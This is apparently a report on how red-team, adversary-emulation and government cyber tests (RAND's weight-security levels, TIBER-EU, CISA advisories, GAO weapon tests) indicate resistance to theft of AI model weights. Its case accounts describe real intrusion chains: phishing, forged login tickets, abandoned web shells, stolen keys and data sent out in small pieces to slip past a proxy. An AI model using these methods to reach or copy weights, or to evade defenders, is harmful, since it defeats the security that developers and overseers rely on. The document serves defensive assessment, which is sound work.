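# Red-team and adversary-emulation results as indicators of resistance to AI model weight theft

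## Model weights, attackers and simulated attacks

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models secret, partly to protect their investment and partly because a thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether a capable attacker could steal the weights, and developers don't find it easy either. One source of evidence is the simulated attack, in which a developer or a public authority sends testers against the real defences and records how far they get, how long they need and whether anyone notices.

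### Where the weights sit

Much of the vocabulary for this threat comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them then working at frontier AI companies. RAND singled out the weights because training a model costs far more than running it. At the time, reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Someone who steals the weights pays only the running costs. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

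A developer cannot keep the only copy of a model's weights in isolated storage, because running the model requires loading them onto other machines. RAND (2024) distinguishes five environments that need protection: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public service over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. The training cluster writes copies to storage, researchers load them for experiments, and the inference servers that answer customers hold copies too. A cloud company may own these machines. With each additional copy, more hardware and more administrators have some access to the weights.

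Stealing weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A developer can close the account of a customer it catches misusing its public service, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, which the thief can duplicate and pass on. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

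Frontier weights fill terabytes, and their size gives the defender a physical advantage. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but about 185 days if hardware caps the outgoing rate at one megabit per second. RAND includes such hardware limits among the measures for its higher levels of protection. An attacker who reaches the weights may therefore still be unable to get them out (exfiltration), and a test that stops once the weights are reached does not show whether exfiltration would have succeeded.

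### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each class covers operations roughly comparable to the one described in its row of the table, or weaker.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Skill and backing | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Limited professional expertise; no infrastructure or prior access | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
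| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable in information security; personal infrastructure, no prior access | SL2: likely thwarts most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced professionals with major infrastructure but no prior access; or an insider with far fewer means and real access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
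| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations; state resources such as legal cover | SL4: likely thwarts most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of the public state of the art; access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations |

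RAND uses the word "likely" in its definitions of the first four levels, but its wording for SL5, in the last row, is weaker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept both scales unchanged when it extended the scheme from weights to the research know-how behind them, so the definitions are still current.

OC3 includes both ten outside hackers with a million dollars and a disgruntled researcher who has almost no budget but already has a login. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Testing the defenses against each requires a different starting point, because an exercise that begins outside the company and fails to get in doesn't show whether the researcher would be stopped.

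RAND defines each security level by the attacks that the system would stop. It also gives a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that experts judged to be the minimum, but warns that these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every measure and still be wrong about which attacks its system would stop. This is the main reason to test the system with simulated attacks, and from SL2 upwards RAND's benchmarks include some form of outside testing.

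### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four groups are more or less ordinary hacking:

- running unauthorised code, sometimes through a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its maker, for which no fix exists)
- stealing or guessing credentials, or widening access already gained
- breaking the access-control system
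- going round that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights.

Another group of attacks is specific to AI and includes tampering with machine-learning software and reconstructing a model from its answers. A further group involves interception and includes wiretaps, attacks on networks with no outside connection, and reading signals that leak from equipment.

The three remaining groups of attack vectors extend beyond the company's own network. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder compromises a product the developer uses, outside code that its engineers build into their own, or a vendor that holds its information. Physical attacks range from planting a rigged device (RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a computer) to an armed break-in. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion and placing an agent through the hiring process. Brass-Gershovich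 and colleagues point out that each vector is a single technique and that a real campaign will typically chain several.

For each vector and attacker class, RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation succeeds, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (above 80 percent). Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3. Placing an agent as a job candidate scores 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, and "success" means a real step towards the weights, which may fall well short of taking them. Repeated attempts have a higher chance of success. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 67 percent. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

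The scores are rounded expert opinions rather than measurements. The experts largely agreed about hacking and the three weaker attacker classes, but disagreed about OC4 and OC5 and about physical, supply-chain and human routes. RAND thinks the estimates may well be too low for the most capable attackers, since many state operations never become known.

Simulated attacks also give the weakest evidence about resistance to state attackers. In RAND's table, nine attack vectors score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the two state classes, though RAND's text gives the number as "eight" in one place and "about a dozen" in another. Six of the nine are physical intrusions or human intelligence, and they include an armed break-in and a military takeover, which no hired tester will rehearse.

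### Kinds of simulated attack

The names for these tests are used loosely. The public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven definitions of *penetration testing*. One covers only tests of a piece of software and its components, while another describes evaluators launching real attacks on real systems with the tools attackers use. The glossary's definition of a *red team exercise* is more settled. It is a simulated adversarial attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The distinctions below are the usual ones, though a given contract may not keep to them.

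| Type | Goal | Secrecy | Length | Starting access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Find and exploit weaknesses in a defined set of systems | Security staff usually know | Days or weeks | Often documentation or test accounts |
| Red-team exercise | Reach an objective, such as the weight store, and see whether defenders notice | Defenders usually do not know | Weeks or months | None, or an "assumed breach" such as an employee's laptop |
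| Adversary emulation | Reach the objective by the known methods of one particular attacker | As in a red-team exercise | Weeks or months | Whatever that attacker could plausibly hold |
| Threat-led test | Reach objectives in live systems, along scenarios drawn from intelligence about likely attackers | Only a small control team knows | At least 12 weeks of active testing under European rules | Usually outside, with help if testers stall |

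The European rules in the last row are the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote mainly for financial firms but which any sector may use. The ECB justifies it on the grounds that a penetration test often examines one system in isolation and so misses how an attacker would combine people, processes and technology across the whole organisation.

Of the four, adversary emulation most closely reproduces a known attacker, which also limits what it can show. If a particular state group's methods from last year fail, the developer has learned something about those methods but little about what the group will try next. The ECB tries to reduce this problem by having testers combine techniques from several attackers, and one of the three scenarios in a test may use methods not yet seen in real attacks.

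The length of these tests limits what any of them can represent. A plausible team of six testers working for twelve weeks puts in about 1.4 person-years. Ten people working for three months, which is near the low end of OC3's upper bound, put in 2.5 person-years, and the upper bound for OC4 is 100 person-years.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose an AI developer runs a test modelled on TIBER-EU. A small control team inside the company manages the test without telling anyone in security operations. Within six months of the formal start, the team writes a scope listing the critical functions and the systems that support them, and sets at least one "flag", an objective the testers must try to reach, for each system. For the weight store, a sensible flag would be a harmless marker file stored next to the weights, so that testers can succeed without creating another unsecured copy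 of the weights.

An outside intelligence firm then spends four to six weeks studying the company as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and careless posts by employees, and profiles the groups most likely to attack. The control team uses these findings to select at least three scenarios. The testers take another two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan that specifies the simulated attacker, the expected path, and the methods the testers are forbidden to use.

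Active testing has three phases, which the ECB calls in, through and out. In the first, the testers might get in by tricking an engineer into giving up a password. In the second, they use lateral movement, going from one internal system to the next with the access they gain on each, until they reach the flag. In the third, they carry out the theft, or a safe imitation of it, and withdraw. They log every action. If a defender clearly catches them, the control team looks for a way to continue without revealing the test to everyone else.

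Testers who get stuck may receive a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, but the control team is not allowed to hand them the flag or switch off a security control. The ECB reasons that a real attacker could have months to find what the testers lack the time or the legal right to find. I think this is a reasonable way to learn about the inner defences, but the result no longer measures the outer ones, because a team that reached the weights after a leg-up hasn't shown whether it could have got in alone. The record has to separate what testers achieved with a leg-up from what they achieved without one, and the ECB requires them to report every leg-up.

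After the attack ends, the company tells its defenders about the test. The testers report within four weeks which flags they reached, which paths failed and which weaknesses they found. The defenders compare that report with their own logs and record what they detected, and the two sides replay the attack together. The company then writes a remediation plan that lists causes, fixes, priorities and the people responsible. If every stage takes the time normally allowed, more than a year can pass between the formal start and that plan, and the developer may well have rebuilt the tested systems by then.

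At the end of the test, the supervising authority attests that the test followed the framework, but this does not show whether the fixes work. To check the fixes, the developer needs a retest, in which testers try the reported weakness again and look for an easy way around the repair. Waiting for the next full exercise would be slow, since the ECB treats three years as the normal interval.

### Results that can serve as an indicator

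A key risk indicator is a measurement that an organisation tracks to show whether a risk is rising, with a value at which someone must act. A TIBER-EU test does not produce one by itself, because the ECB deliberately gives no pass or fail. It does leave records from which a developer could take several measurements:

- Whether the testers reached the goal. This is the easiest result to report and the easiest to misread, since it depends on the scope, the time allowed and any leg-ups.
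- The furthest stage they reached. Testers who fail at the front door and testers who fail one step from the weight store both "did not reach the goal", and the second result is much more worrying.
- The effort they spent, in tester-days and money, with outside help listed separately. This is the figure that allows a rough comparison with RAND's attacker classes.
- Detection: which actions the defenders noticed, how soon, and whether they responded before the testers could have copied the weights out. An alert that nobody reads for a week counts for little if the copy takes an afternoon.
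- The share of findings fixed, and how long the fixes took. Only findings that pass a retest should count, because a closed ticket shows that somebody did some work on the flaw, and the flaw may still be there.

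## Unannounced red-team tests by the US cybersecurity agency CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, helps federal agencies and critical infrastructure, such as water and power, defend their networks. Its red team attacks some of these organisations, and CISA publishes step-by-step accounts of a few of these tests. CISA does not name the organisations or identify any of them as an AI developer. The accounts are still relevant to weight theft because each describes how the team moved from the open internet towards the systems the organisation most wanted to protect, and who noticed.

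Three advisories give the fullest accounts of these tests. CISA (2023) describes a test of a large infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. Advisory AA24-193A describes SILENTSHIELD, a much longer test of a federal civilian agency. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024) covers another infrastructure organisation, where the testers got in through a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets anyone who finds it run commands there.

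CISA tests infrastructure organisations at their request, but US law allows it to test federal agencies without notice or permission. In all three cases, a few insiders, called trusted agents, were in contact with the testers, but the staff who monitor the networks apparently did not know about the tests at the start. "Unannounced" here therefore means unannounced to those staff.

| | Infrastructure test, AA23-059A | SILENTSHIELD, AA24-193A | Web-shell test, AA24-326A |
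|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months in 2022 | About eight months in 2023: five of attack, three of joint work | About three months |
| Notice | The organisation asked for the test | None; CISA told the security team after five months | The organisation asked for the test |
| Starting access | None | None | None |
| Way in | Phishing | An unpatched web server and, separately, phishing | A web shell already on the server |
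| Furthest point | Workstations next to two sensitive systems | The most sensitive servers, and a machine at a partner agency | Several sensitive systems, but not the industrial control network |
| What stopped the team | A login prompt at one system, lack of time at the other | Nothing decisive before the joint phase | No path to the control network; defenders also slowed the team |
| Did defenders notice? | Not during the covert phase | In fragments that nobody put together | Yes, after CISA warned them about the way in |

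### One step short of the target

In the 2022 infrastructure test, the testers had more than three million internet addresses to search and found nothing easy to exploit, so they targeted employees instead. They emailed seven people, exchanged messages with some of them, and invited them to an online meeting whose web page delivered a malicious file, which two people ran. From one of those two workstations, the testers read the directory of the Windows network and learned that several ordinary accounts had administrator rights on a document server. They phished the holder of one such account and took over the server.

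That server stored the login tickets of everyone who connected to it. The testers made the domain controller, the machine that verifies logins on a Windows network, connect to it. They used the controller's ticket to obtain the secret key used to create all the other tickets, which let them impersonate almost any account. The organisation had not changed the password behind that key in more than a decade. The testers then took over the device-management software that IT staff use to install programs on employees' computers, and through it gained full control of three workstations whose users worked with the two target systems.

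One target required a multi-factor code, a second proof of identity besides the password, which the testers did not have. On the way to the other target, they had found an administrator's open connection and were preparing to use it when the attack phase ended. CISA judges that such open connections would have let the testers reach any machine available to those three users. If so, the code protects a system only against new logins, because an intruder who waits for the administrator to log in can use the open connection without being asked for a code.

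Nobody challenged the testers during this phase. In a second phase, they deliberately took 13 actions that should provoke a response. CISA states in its summary that the organisation detected none of them, but its table of results lists three reactions: defenders isolated a machine that was copying the directory, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported simulated ransomware. The other ten actions drew no reaction, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine.

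### Five months as a state attacker

CISA's SILENTSHIELD tests imitate a state hacking group. They give testers more time than an ordinary penetration test and measure, among other things, dwell time, which is how long an intruder can remain in a network. During the months-long 2023 test, the testers used more than seven remote-control programs, each with different traces on disk and on the network, so that the discovery of one would not expose the others. They also altered file dates and kept spare accounts in case a defender locked one. After reaching their first goals, they switched to a wider and often cruder mix of methods to find out what would attract the defenders' attention.

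The tested agency had left a known flaw in a web server unpatched for three months, and the testers used it to take over a group of servers running Solaris, a Unix operating system. They found no credentials there for the Windows network. They got into that network separately by phishing an employee, then found a password file that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two powerful accounts listed in the file had passwords more than eight years old. The testers used these accounts to take over the Windows network and reach the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. They then crossed into the network of a partner agency.

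The test imitated a state group's attack imperfectly. The red team simulated known methods, and it left the system logs intact so that the defenders could later reconstruct the attack, which no state group would do. It also told the trusted agents about the unpatched server soon after breaking in. The tested agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly.

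CISA says that its testers remained undetected throughout the first phase. This holds for the tested agency's security team, which did not appear to be investigating them after five months, but there were signs of the intrusion elsewhere in the agency. Security software had quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first phishing payload, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network without telling the security team. When the testers saw administrators examining the Solaris servers, they reinstalled their software under another name. A developer's record of detection should therefore separate the alerts that a tool raised from those that someone read and acted on.

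During the three months of joint work, the testers met the agency's technical staff every week but withheld the file names and internet addresses of their own tools, so that the defenders had to find the intrusion in the agency's own records. Some of those records covered only 60 to 90 days, so after five months the traces from the first two months could already have expired. When the defenders identified one of the testers' programs and wrote a detection rule for it, the rule found several similar programs but missed the other six control systems. CISA attributes this partly to the defenders being used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways. An AI developer that relies on in-house testers could develop the same weakness.

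The joint phase explains results that the covert phase can only record. CISA also reports that the joint phase made the defenders faster against known techniques and helped them uncover methods they had missed. Because they achieved this with the attackers' help, a developer that copies the format should report the two phases separately. An average would hide how the defenders performed when they had no warning of the test.

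### The abandoned web shell

In the web-shell test, the testers first sent phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but a security product the testers had not known about blocked both. The testers then searched public catalogues of internet-connected machines and found an old, unpatched service. While exploiting it, they discovered a web shell that somebody else had installed.

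The organisation's security team had warned management about the outdated software, but management accepted the risk. The security team later opened a vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to find and report flaws, and a participant broke in through the same weakness. The trusted agents believed that the web shell was probably left over from that programme. CISA's summary attributes it, without the "probably", to a third party's earlier security assessment. After the participant's break-in, the organisation put a filter in front of the server but set it to monitor traffic without blocking any.

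An earlier test had found the weakness and the organisation had responded, but the way in was still open. A retest would have shown this. The episode also shows that a security test can itself create a risk. Anyone who commissions a test attack on a weight store needs a list of every tool the testers install and every account they create, and proof that they removed each one.

From the web server, the testers reached a shared drive with the home folders of hundreds of Linux users. They collected 61 private keys for logging in to other machines, and some of the keys gave full control of hundreds of servers. They gained control of a server that IT staff use to configure other systems automatically, and from there they moved to six sensitive systems. About two weeks after breaking in, they had also taken over the Windows domain controller. They could tamper with data from industrial equipment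 but found no path to the separate network where the equipment ran.

CISA considered the testers' entry point so dangerous that it officially notified the organisation during the test. The defenders then hunted for the testers and, over several weeks, cut their access to four machines. CISA credits the defenders with delaying the team considerably. This was the best defensive performance of the three tests, but it is a poor measure of detection, because the defenders knew from the notification where to start. It is better evidence of how well they respond. In SILENTSHIELD, the testers gave a similar warning, and the agency did little beyond installing the patch late.

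The trusted agents and the testers eventually agreed that the defenders should stand down and only report what they saw, so that the exercise could continue. The testers therefore achieved their later results without opposition.

### The same attack against two defenders

CISA published another advisory, AA26-237A, on 25 August 2026. WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for the water sector, explains in *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) that CISA tested a government services organisation and a water utility at the same time with nearly identical methods. Both had asked for the test.

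The utility's defenders took infected machines off the network within 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). At the government organisation nobody responded, and the testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* reports that staff there had closed one genuine alert as a false alarm because they could not work out who owned the server.

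*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) gives the utility a pass, but the utility passed only half of the test. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that after the defenders shut the testers out, the team resumed from an assumed-breach position, with access already inside the network, and the defenders caught only part of what followed. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA's statement that the testers took over the Windows domain and reached sensitive systems at both organisations. An AI developer with the utility's result would need to report both that its defenders caught an outside attack within minutes and that an attack from inside, where a disgruntled researcher would start, succeeded.

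### Staff cuts since 2025

Bennet does not say when the two tests took place, and the date matters because CISA shrank in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* reported that around 300 people had lost their contracts. One of them, the penetration tester Christopher Chenoweth, wrote that the cuts eliminated his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people in all, and a second red team the following week.

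CISA replied in an undated press statement that it had not laid off its red team, that it had ended contracts to save money and avoid duplication, and that its red teams were working "without interruption". Both accounts can be true, because contractors can lose their work without CISA laying off any employees. More cuts came in October 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland's Cybersecurity Agency* (2025) reported that CISA was among the agencies dismissing staff. Harris (2025), in *CISA Hit By More Layoffs Amid Government Shutdown*, put CISA's losses for the year at almost 1,000 employees.

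Those figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many testers remain. The 2026 advisory shows that CISA still publishes results, but if the tests it describes took place before the cuts, they are not evidence of what the team can do now. The programme has survived, probably with fewer people, and CISA may not have the staff to give an AI company a test as long as SILENTSHIELD.

### Which tests become public

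In all five of these tests, the attackers took over the organisation's Windows domain. Readers see only the cases that passed two selection steps, so these results do not establish a 100 percent success rate.

The first filter on these results is that infrastructure organisations have to request a test. Those that do may be unusually careful or unusually worried, and these traits would push the results in opposite directions. The organisation in the 2022 test was careful. It ran regular penetration tests, and CISA called its security mature. SILENTSHIELD avoids this problem because CISA can test federal agencies without an invitation, though it still has to choose which agency to attack.

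The second filter is publication. CISA writes these advisories with the tested organisations to teach other defenders. A test in which the team failed to get in after three months would offer fewer lessons than one in which it found a long route through the network. The advisories do not state how many tests CISA chose from. If there were 50, the five published takeovers would be consistent with any true success rate from 10 percent to 100 percent.

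CISA writes that gaining access to the central Windows directory is "not unusual" in most of its red-team engagements, and that defenders who can secure and monitor that directory quickly and effectively are rare. This suggests that the published cases are fairly typical, but CISA gives no numbers. The advisories show that particular failures happen in real organisations, including one that tested itself regularly. An AI developer cannot infer from them how likely those failures are on its own network.

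### If the sensitive system held model weights

If the targets in the 2022 test had been two copies of a model's weights, the organisation could truthfully have announced that professional attackers had tried for three months and failed to reach them. But when time ran out, the attackers would have been undetected, in control of the computers of people who worked with both copies, and planning how to reach one of them. How reassuring the failure is depends on whether a real intruder would also have had to stop that day.

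The control network in the web-shell test held out for a different reason: the testers could not find a path to it from the office network. An AI developer would find this hard to copy because weights in daily use need such paths, so the defences around them have to distinguish legitimate use from theft. In these tests, the attackers repeatedly posed as legitimate users, with stolen keys, forged tickets and the organisation's own management software. A developer that guards its weight store closely but gives less attention to the software that administers the surrounding machines would be vulnerable to the same approach.

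Whether attackers could get the weights out is harder to judge from these results, because the mock thefts involved so little data. In the web-shell test, the testers first tried to send out one gigabyte and failed, probably because a proxy (a relay for outgoing traffic) blocked the transfer. They then succeeded by sending the data in 100-megabyte pieces, and the organisation cut the connection hours after the data had left. A two-terabyte model is 2,000 times as large, so the defenders might well have cut the connection before a copy was complete.

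A more worrying figure comes from SILENTSHIELD, where a fault in one of the testers' programs caused 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify it as anomalous. At 8 gigabytes a day, an intruder could remove about 1.2 terabytes in five months. Even the strict hardware limit in RAND's example, one megabit per second, allows 10.8 gigabytes a day, or about 1.6 terabytes in five months, which is four fifths of a two-terabyte model. These estimates assume that nobody notices the steady flow, which is far from certain. A limit on outgoing data gives defenders more time to find the intruder, but they still have to do so before the transfer is complete.

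CISA does not report how many people took part in each test or what they spent, so the tests cannot be matched exactly to RAND's attacker classes. SILENTSHIELD's covert phase was comparable in length to the "several months" RAND gives an OC3 crime syndicate, and much shorter than the year it gives a standard state operation. A syndicate could also have used the testers' methods, which were phishing, a published flaw, old passwords and stray keys. If testers like these reached a developer's weights, that would be strong evidence that better-equipped attackers could too. Their failure would reveal little about whether the developer could resist a state, because the teams attacked only over the network.

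A developer would also have to decide which networks the test should cover. SILENTSHIELD's testers crossed into a partner agency's network through a trust relationship between the two networks. CISA notes that regular assessments rarely cover such routes, partly because another organisation owns the network and legal agreements restrict testing. A test limited to an AI developer's own network likewise leaves out any copies of the weights on a cloud company's machines.

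## Cyber tests of US weapon systems

The US military has testers attack the computers in its own weapons, and the published results cover more systems than CISA's advisories do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress, and its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviews tests from 2012 to 2017 of weapons still under development, such as aircraft, ships and communication systems. An enemy may want to disable or control a weapon, while someone stealing model weights only has to copy files. But the Pentagon, like a frontier AI developer, has to assume that states will attack, and it has its own professional testers.

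GAO selected test reports from every branch of the armed forces and interviewed officials from nine large programmes it chose deliberately, so its individual cases are illustrations rather than a statistical sample. It names no weapon because the vulnerabilities are classified. GAO found that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years, late in their development, had "mission-critical" vulnerabilities. CISA's selected advisories cannot support such a general claim. However, GAO's finding excludes programmes that had never had a cyber test, and a programme could still fix a flaw before its weapon entered service.

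### A day to full control

In one test, a team of two got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems ran commercial or open-source software with the maker's default password, which testers looked up on the internet. Scanning a system, a basic step that most attackers would take, sometimes shut parts of it down, and one test ended because a scan raised safety concerns.

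Once inside a system, testers could often move through it and widen their access until they controlled some or all of it. One team took over the operators' terminals and watched their screens live. Another made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. The case most relevant to weight theft is a team that downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. That is a hundred times the size of the mock thefts in CISA's tests and a twentieth the size of a two-terabyte model, though GAO does not say how long the download took.

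The Pentagon sorts attackers into four tiers: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. Moderate attackers can write their own malware, and advanced ones run long campaigns that draw on several sources of intelligence. According to GAO, the testers used nascent to moderate tools and techniques, so they got these results without needing the skills of a leading state.

Some programmes did better. One system satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but failed to stop insiders and "near-siders", the Pentagon's term for people who have physical access to a system but no permission to use it, such as visitors touring a ship. Reporting only the remote result would have made this system look secure.

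### Known flaws and ignored alarms

One test team took control of a weapon system through vulnerabilities that an earlier assessment had reported. The programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities in that assessment. Its officials said that they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had implemented it, and they blamed a contractor's error. In a separate test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities from earlier assessments. Repair rates like these could serve as a separate indicator. They also affect how to interpret the first team's intrusion, which mainly shows that the programme failed to fix known vulnerabilities.

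Software vulnerabilities in weapons are hard to fix quickly. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive fixes only when they return to a particular location. An AI developer faces fewer of these obstacles when fixing its servers, although it may also hesitate to interrupt a training run.

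GAO's examples of failed detection resemble CISA's. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and in another test the defenders missed a team that was deliberately noisy. On one system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. Elsewhere, testers imitated an attack by rebooting the system, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

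When operators failed to notice an attack, the testers told them about it to see how they would respond. Some still could not respond effectively. In one test, the operators noticed the intrusion and tried to block the testers, who easily got around the block.

### What the testers could not do

Most of the tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Outside events cut one test short, so the team had only 41 hours with the system. Officials told GAO that a determined adversary could spend months or years on the same target. With so little time, testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every weakness. A programme that fixes every weakness in a test report may therefore still have others that the testers did not find.

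The scope of the tests was narrow as well. They generally left out industrial control systems and devices without an internet connection, and none of those GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. Other limits applied to particular weapons, and several of them have close equivalents at an AI developer:

| Limit in the weapon tests | Likely equivalent in a test of weight security |
|---|---|
| A system used its contractor's corporate network, which testers could not attack | The weights sit on a cloud company's machines, outside the agreed scope |
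| Testers could not use classified networks to attack the weapon | The developer excludes its most sensitive research cluster |
| A laboratory test simulated the weapon's outside communications | Testers attack a copy of the production system with no customers or suppliers attached |

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests and reports on them to Congress every year. According to DOT&E, relatively simple radio attacks critically disrupted missions in tests during fiscal year 2023. A Pentagon spokesman told DefenseScoop that such attacks become more attractive to an adversary as the military's ground networks become more secure. An AI developer that strengthens its office network should likewise expect attackers to try other routes, which a test confined to that network would miss.

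As in CISA's tests, these limits make a successful intrusion more informative than a failed one. An enemy with more time and better tools could probably repeat the success until someone fixes the flaw. A team that fails may have met good defences, but it may also have run out of time or needed a route that the rules prohibited. Failure to break in within 41 hours is therefore weak evidence that a system would resist an attacker who can spend a year.

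### Were the tests realistic?

Many programme officials, including some whose systems had never had a cyber assessment, told GAO that their systems were secure and pointed to the security controls they had installed. GAO replies that controls work only if they are properly designed and installed. One system, for example, restricted each user's access but left its internal traffic unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password. RAND warns about its benchmark lists for the same reason.

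Other officials who had received bad test results questioned them. Some objected that the testers had more access and information than a real adversary would. Others complained that testers had asked for details of the system's design, and argued that a test was unrealistic if the programme had to point out the weak spots.

According to GAO, the test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, dismissed the objections because real adversaries do not face the testers' limits on time and money. Testers receive information and access to make up for those limits, so that a short test comes closer to an attack by a moderate or advanced adversary.

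This answer is good where the adversary is a state, which could use months of reconnaissance or a recruited employee to learn what the testers were told. It is weaker for amateurs and ordinary criminals, who might never obtain the design documents. The officials' objection therefore limits the conclusion but does not refute it, because the flaw was real and anyone with the same knowledge could have used it. Extra information also does not make up for simple tools, so if a team with full design documents but only publicly available software fails, that does not show that the system would resist an advanced attacker.

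### Red teams since 2018

Pentagon reports have continued to describe testers as weaker than the attackers they imitate. MeriTalk quotes DOT&E as finding in fiscal year 2018 that a gap remained between its red teams and advanced attackers. Some red teams were finding it harder to get in, but DOT&E judged that the defences were not improving faster than foreign adversaries. Test results could therefore have improved while the risk stayed the same or rose.

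The gaps that DOT&E most often found in attempts to imitate advanced attackers included too little time on the network, limited tools, poor techniques, unrealistic rules and a failure to plan a whole campaign (Breaking Defense, 2022). Most of these match what GAO had described four years earlier.

The military's interest in realistic cyber exercises has grown faster than its supply of testers. In 2015, Federal News Network reported that DOT&E partly blamed the Pentagon's cyber weaknesses on commanders' reluctance to include realistic cyber threats in training. By fiscal year 2023, many commands were making their exercises more realistic, and DOT&E wanted more red-team resources to meet the demand. Meanwhile, the number of assessments in DOT&E's cyber programme, which tests military networks and missions as well as individual systems, had hardly changed. ExecutiveGov gives more than 50 for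 fiscal year 2018, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* gives 45 for 2021, and the DOT&E chapter for 2022 gives 49 and reports "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls".

The shortage is of people skilled at imitating a state attacker. GAO (2025) counted about 61,000 military and civilian personnel in the Pentagon's cyberspace organisations, plus more than 9,500 contractors, but most cyber work does not require this skill. In 2018, test officials told GAO that staff tended to leave for better-paid private-sector jobs once they had gained experience. GAO cited a 2014 RAND estimate that the most capable specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above the Pentagon's pay scale. AI developers can afford such salaries, so they may be able to hire good testers more easily than the government bodies that might one day check their results can.

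DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that demand for adversarial cyber testing is still growing and calls for more trained testers and fully staffed red teams. Congress had ordered a review of the Pentagon's cyber red teams and a plan for them. DOT&E lists both as complete, but the teams are evidently still short of staff.

It is still unclear how much the 2025 staff cuts worsened this shortage. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E says it plans to study the Pentagon's testing workforce to understand the effect of "recent T&E [test and evaluation] workforce reductions" and to find out where expertise is missing. The shortage predates the cuts. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the testers lacked facilities, tools and expertise in cyber and other new fields.

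DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in fiscal year 2025, compared with 40 of 132, or 30 percent, over the previous nine years. It judged four of the other six not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. With only 12 systems, the increase could be due to chance. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of passing, six or more would pass in about 12 percent of years. DOT&E also judges different systems each year, and "survivable" covers missiles and jamming as well as hacking.

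DOT&E judged the adequacy of the testing itself for 26 systems and rated it fully adequate for only 16. The limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers, a restriction GAO had criticised in 2018.

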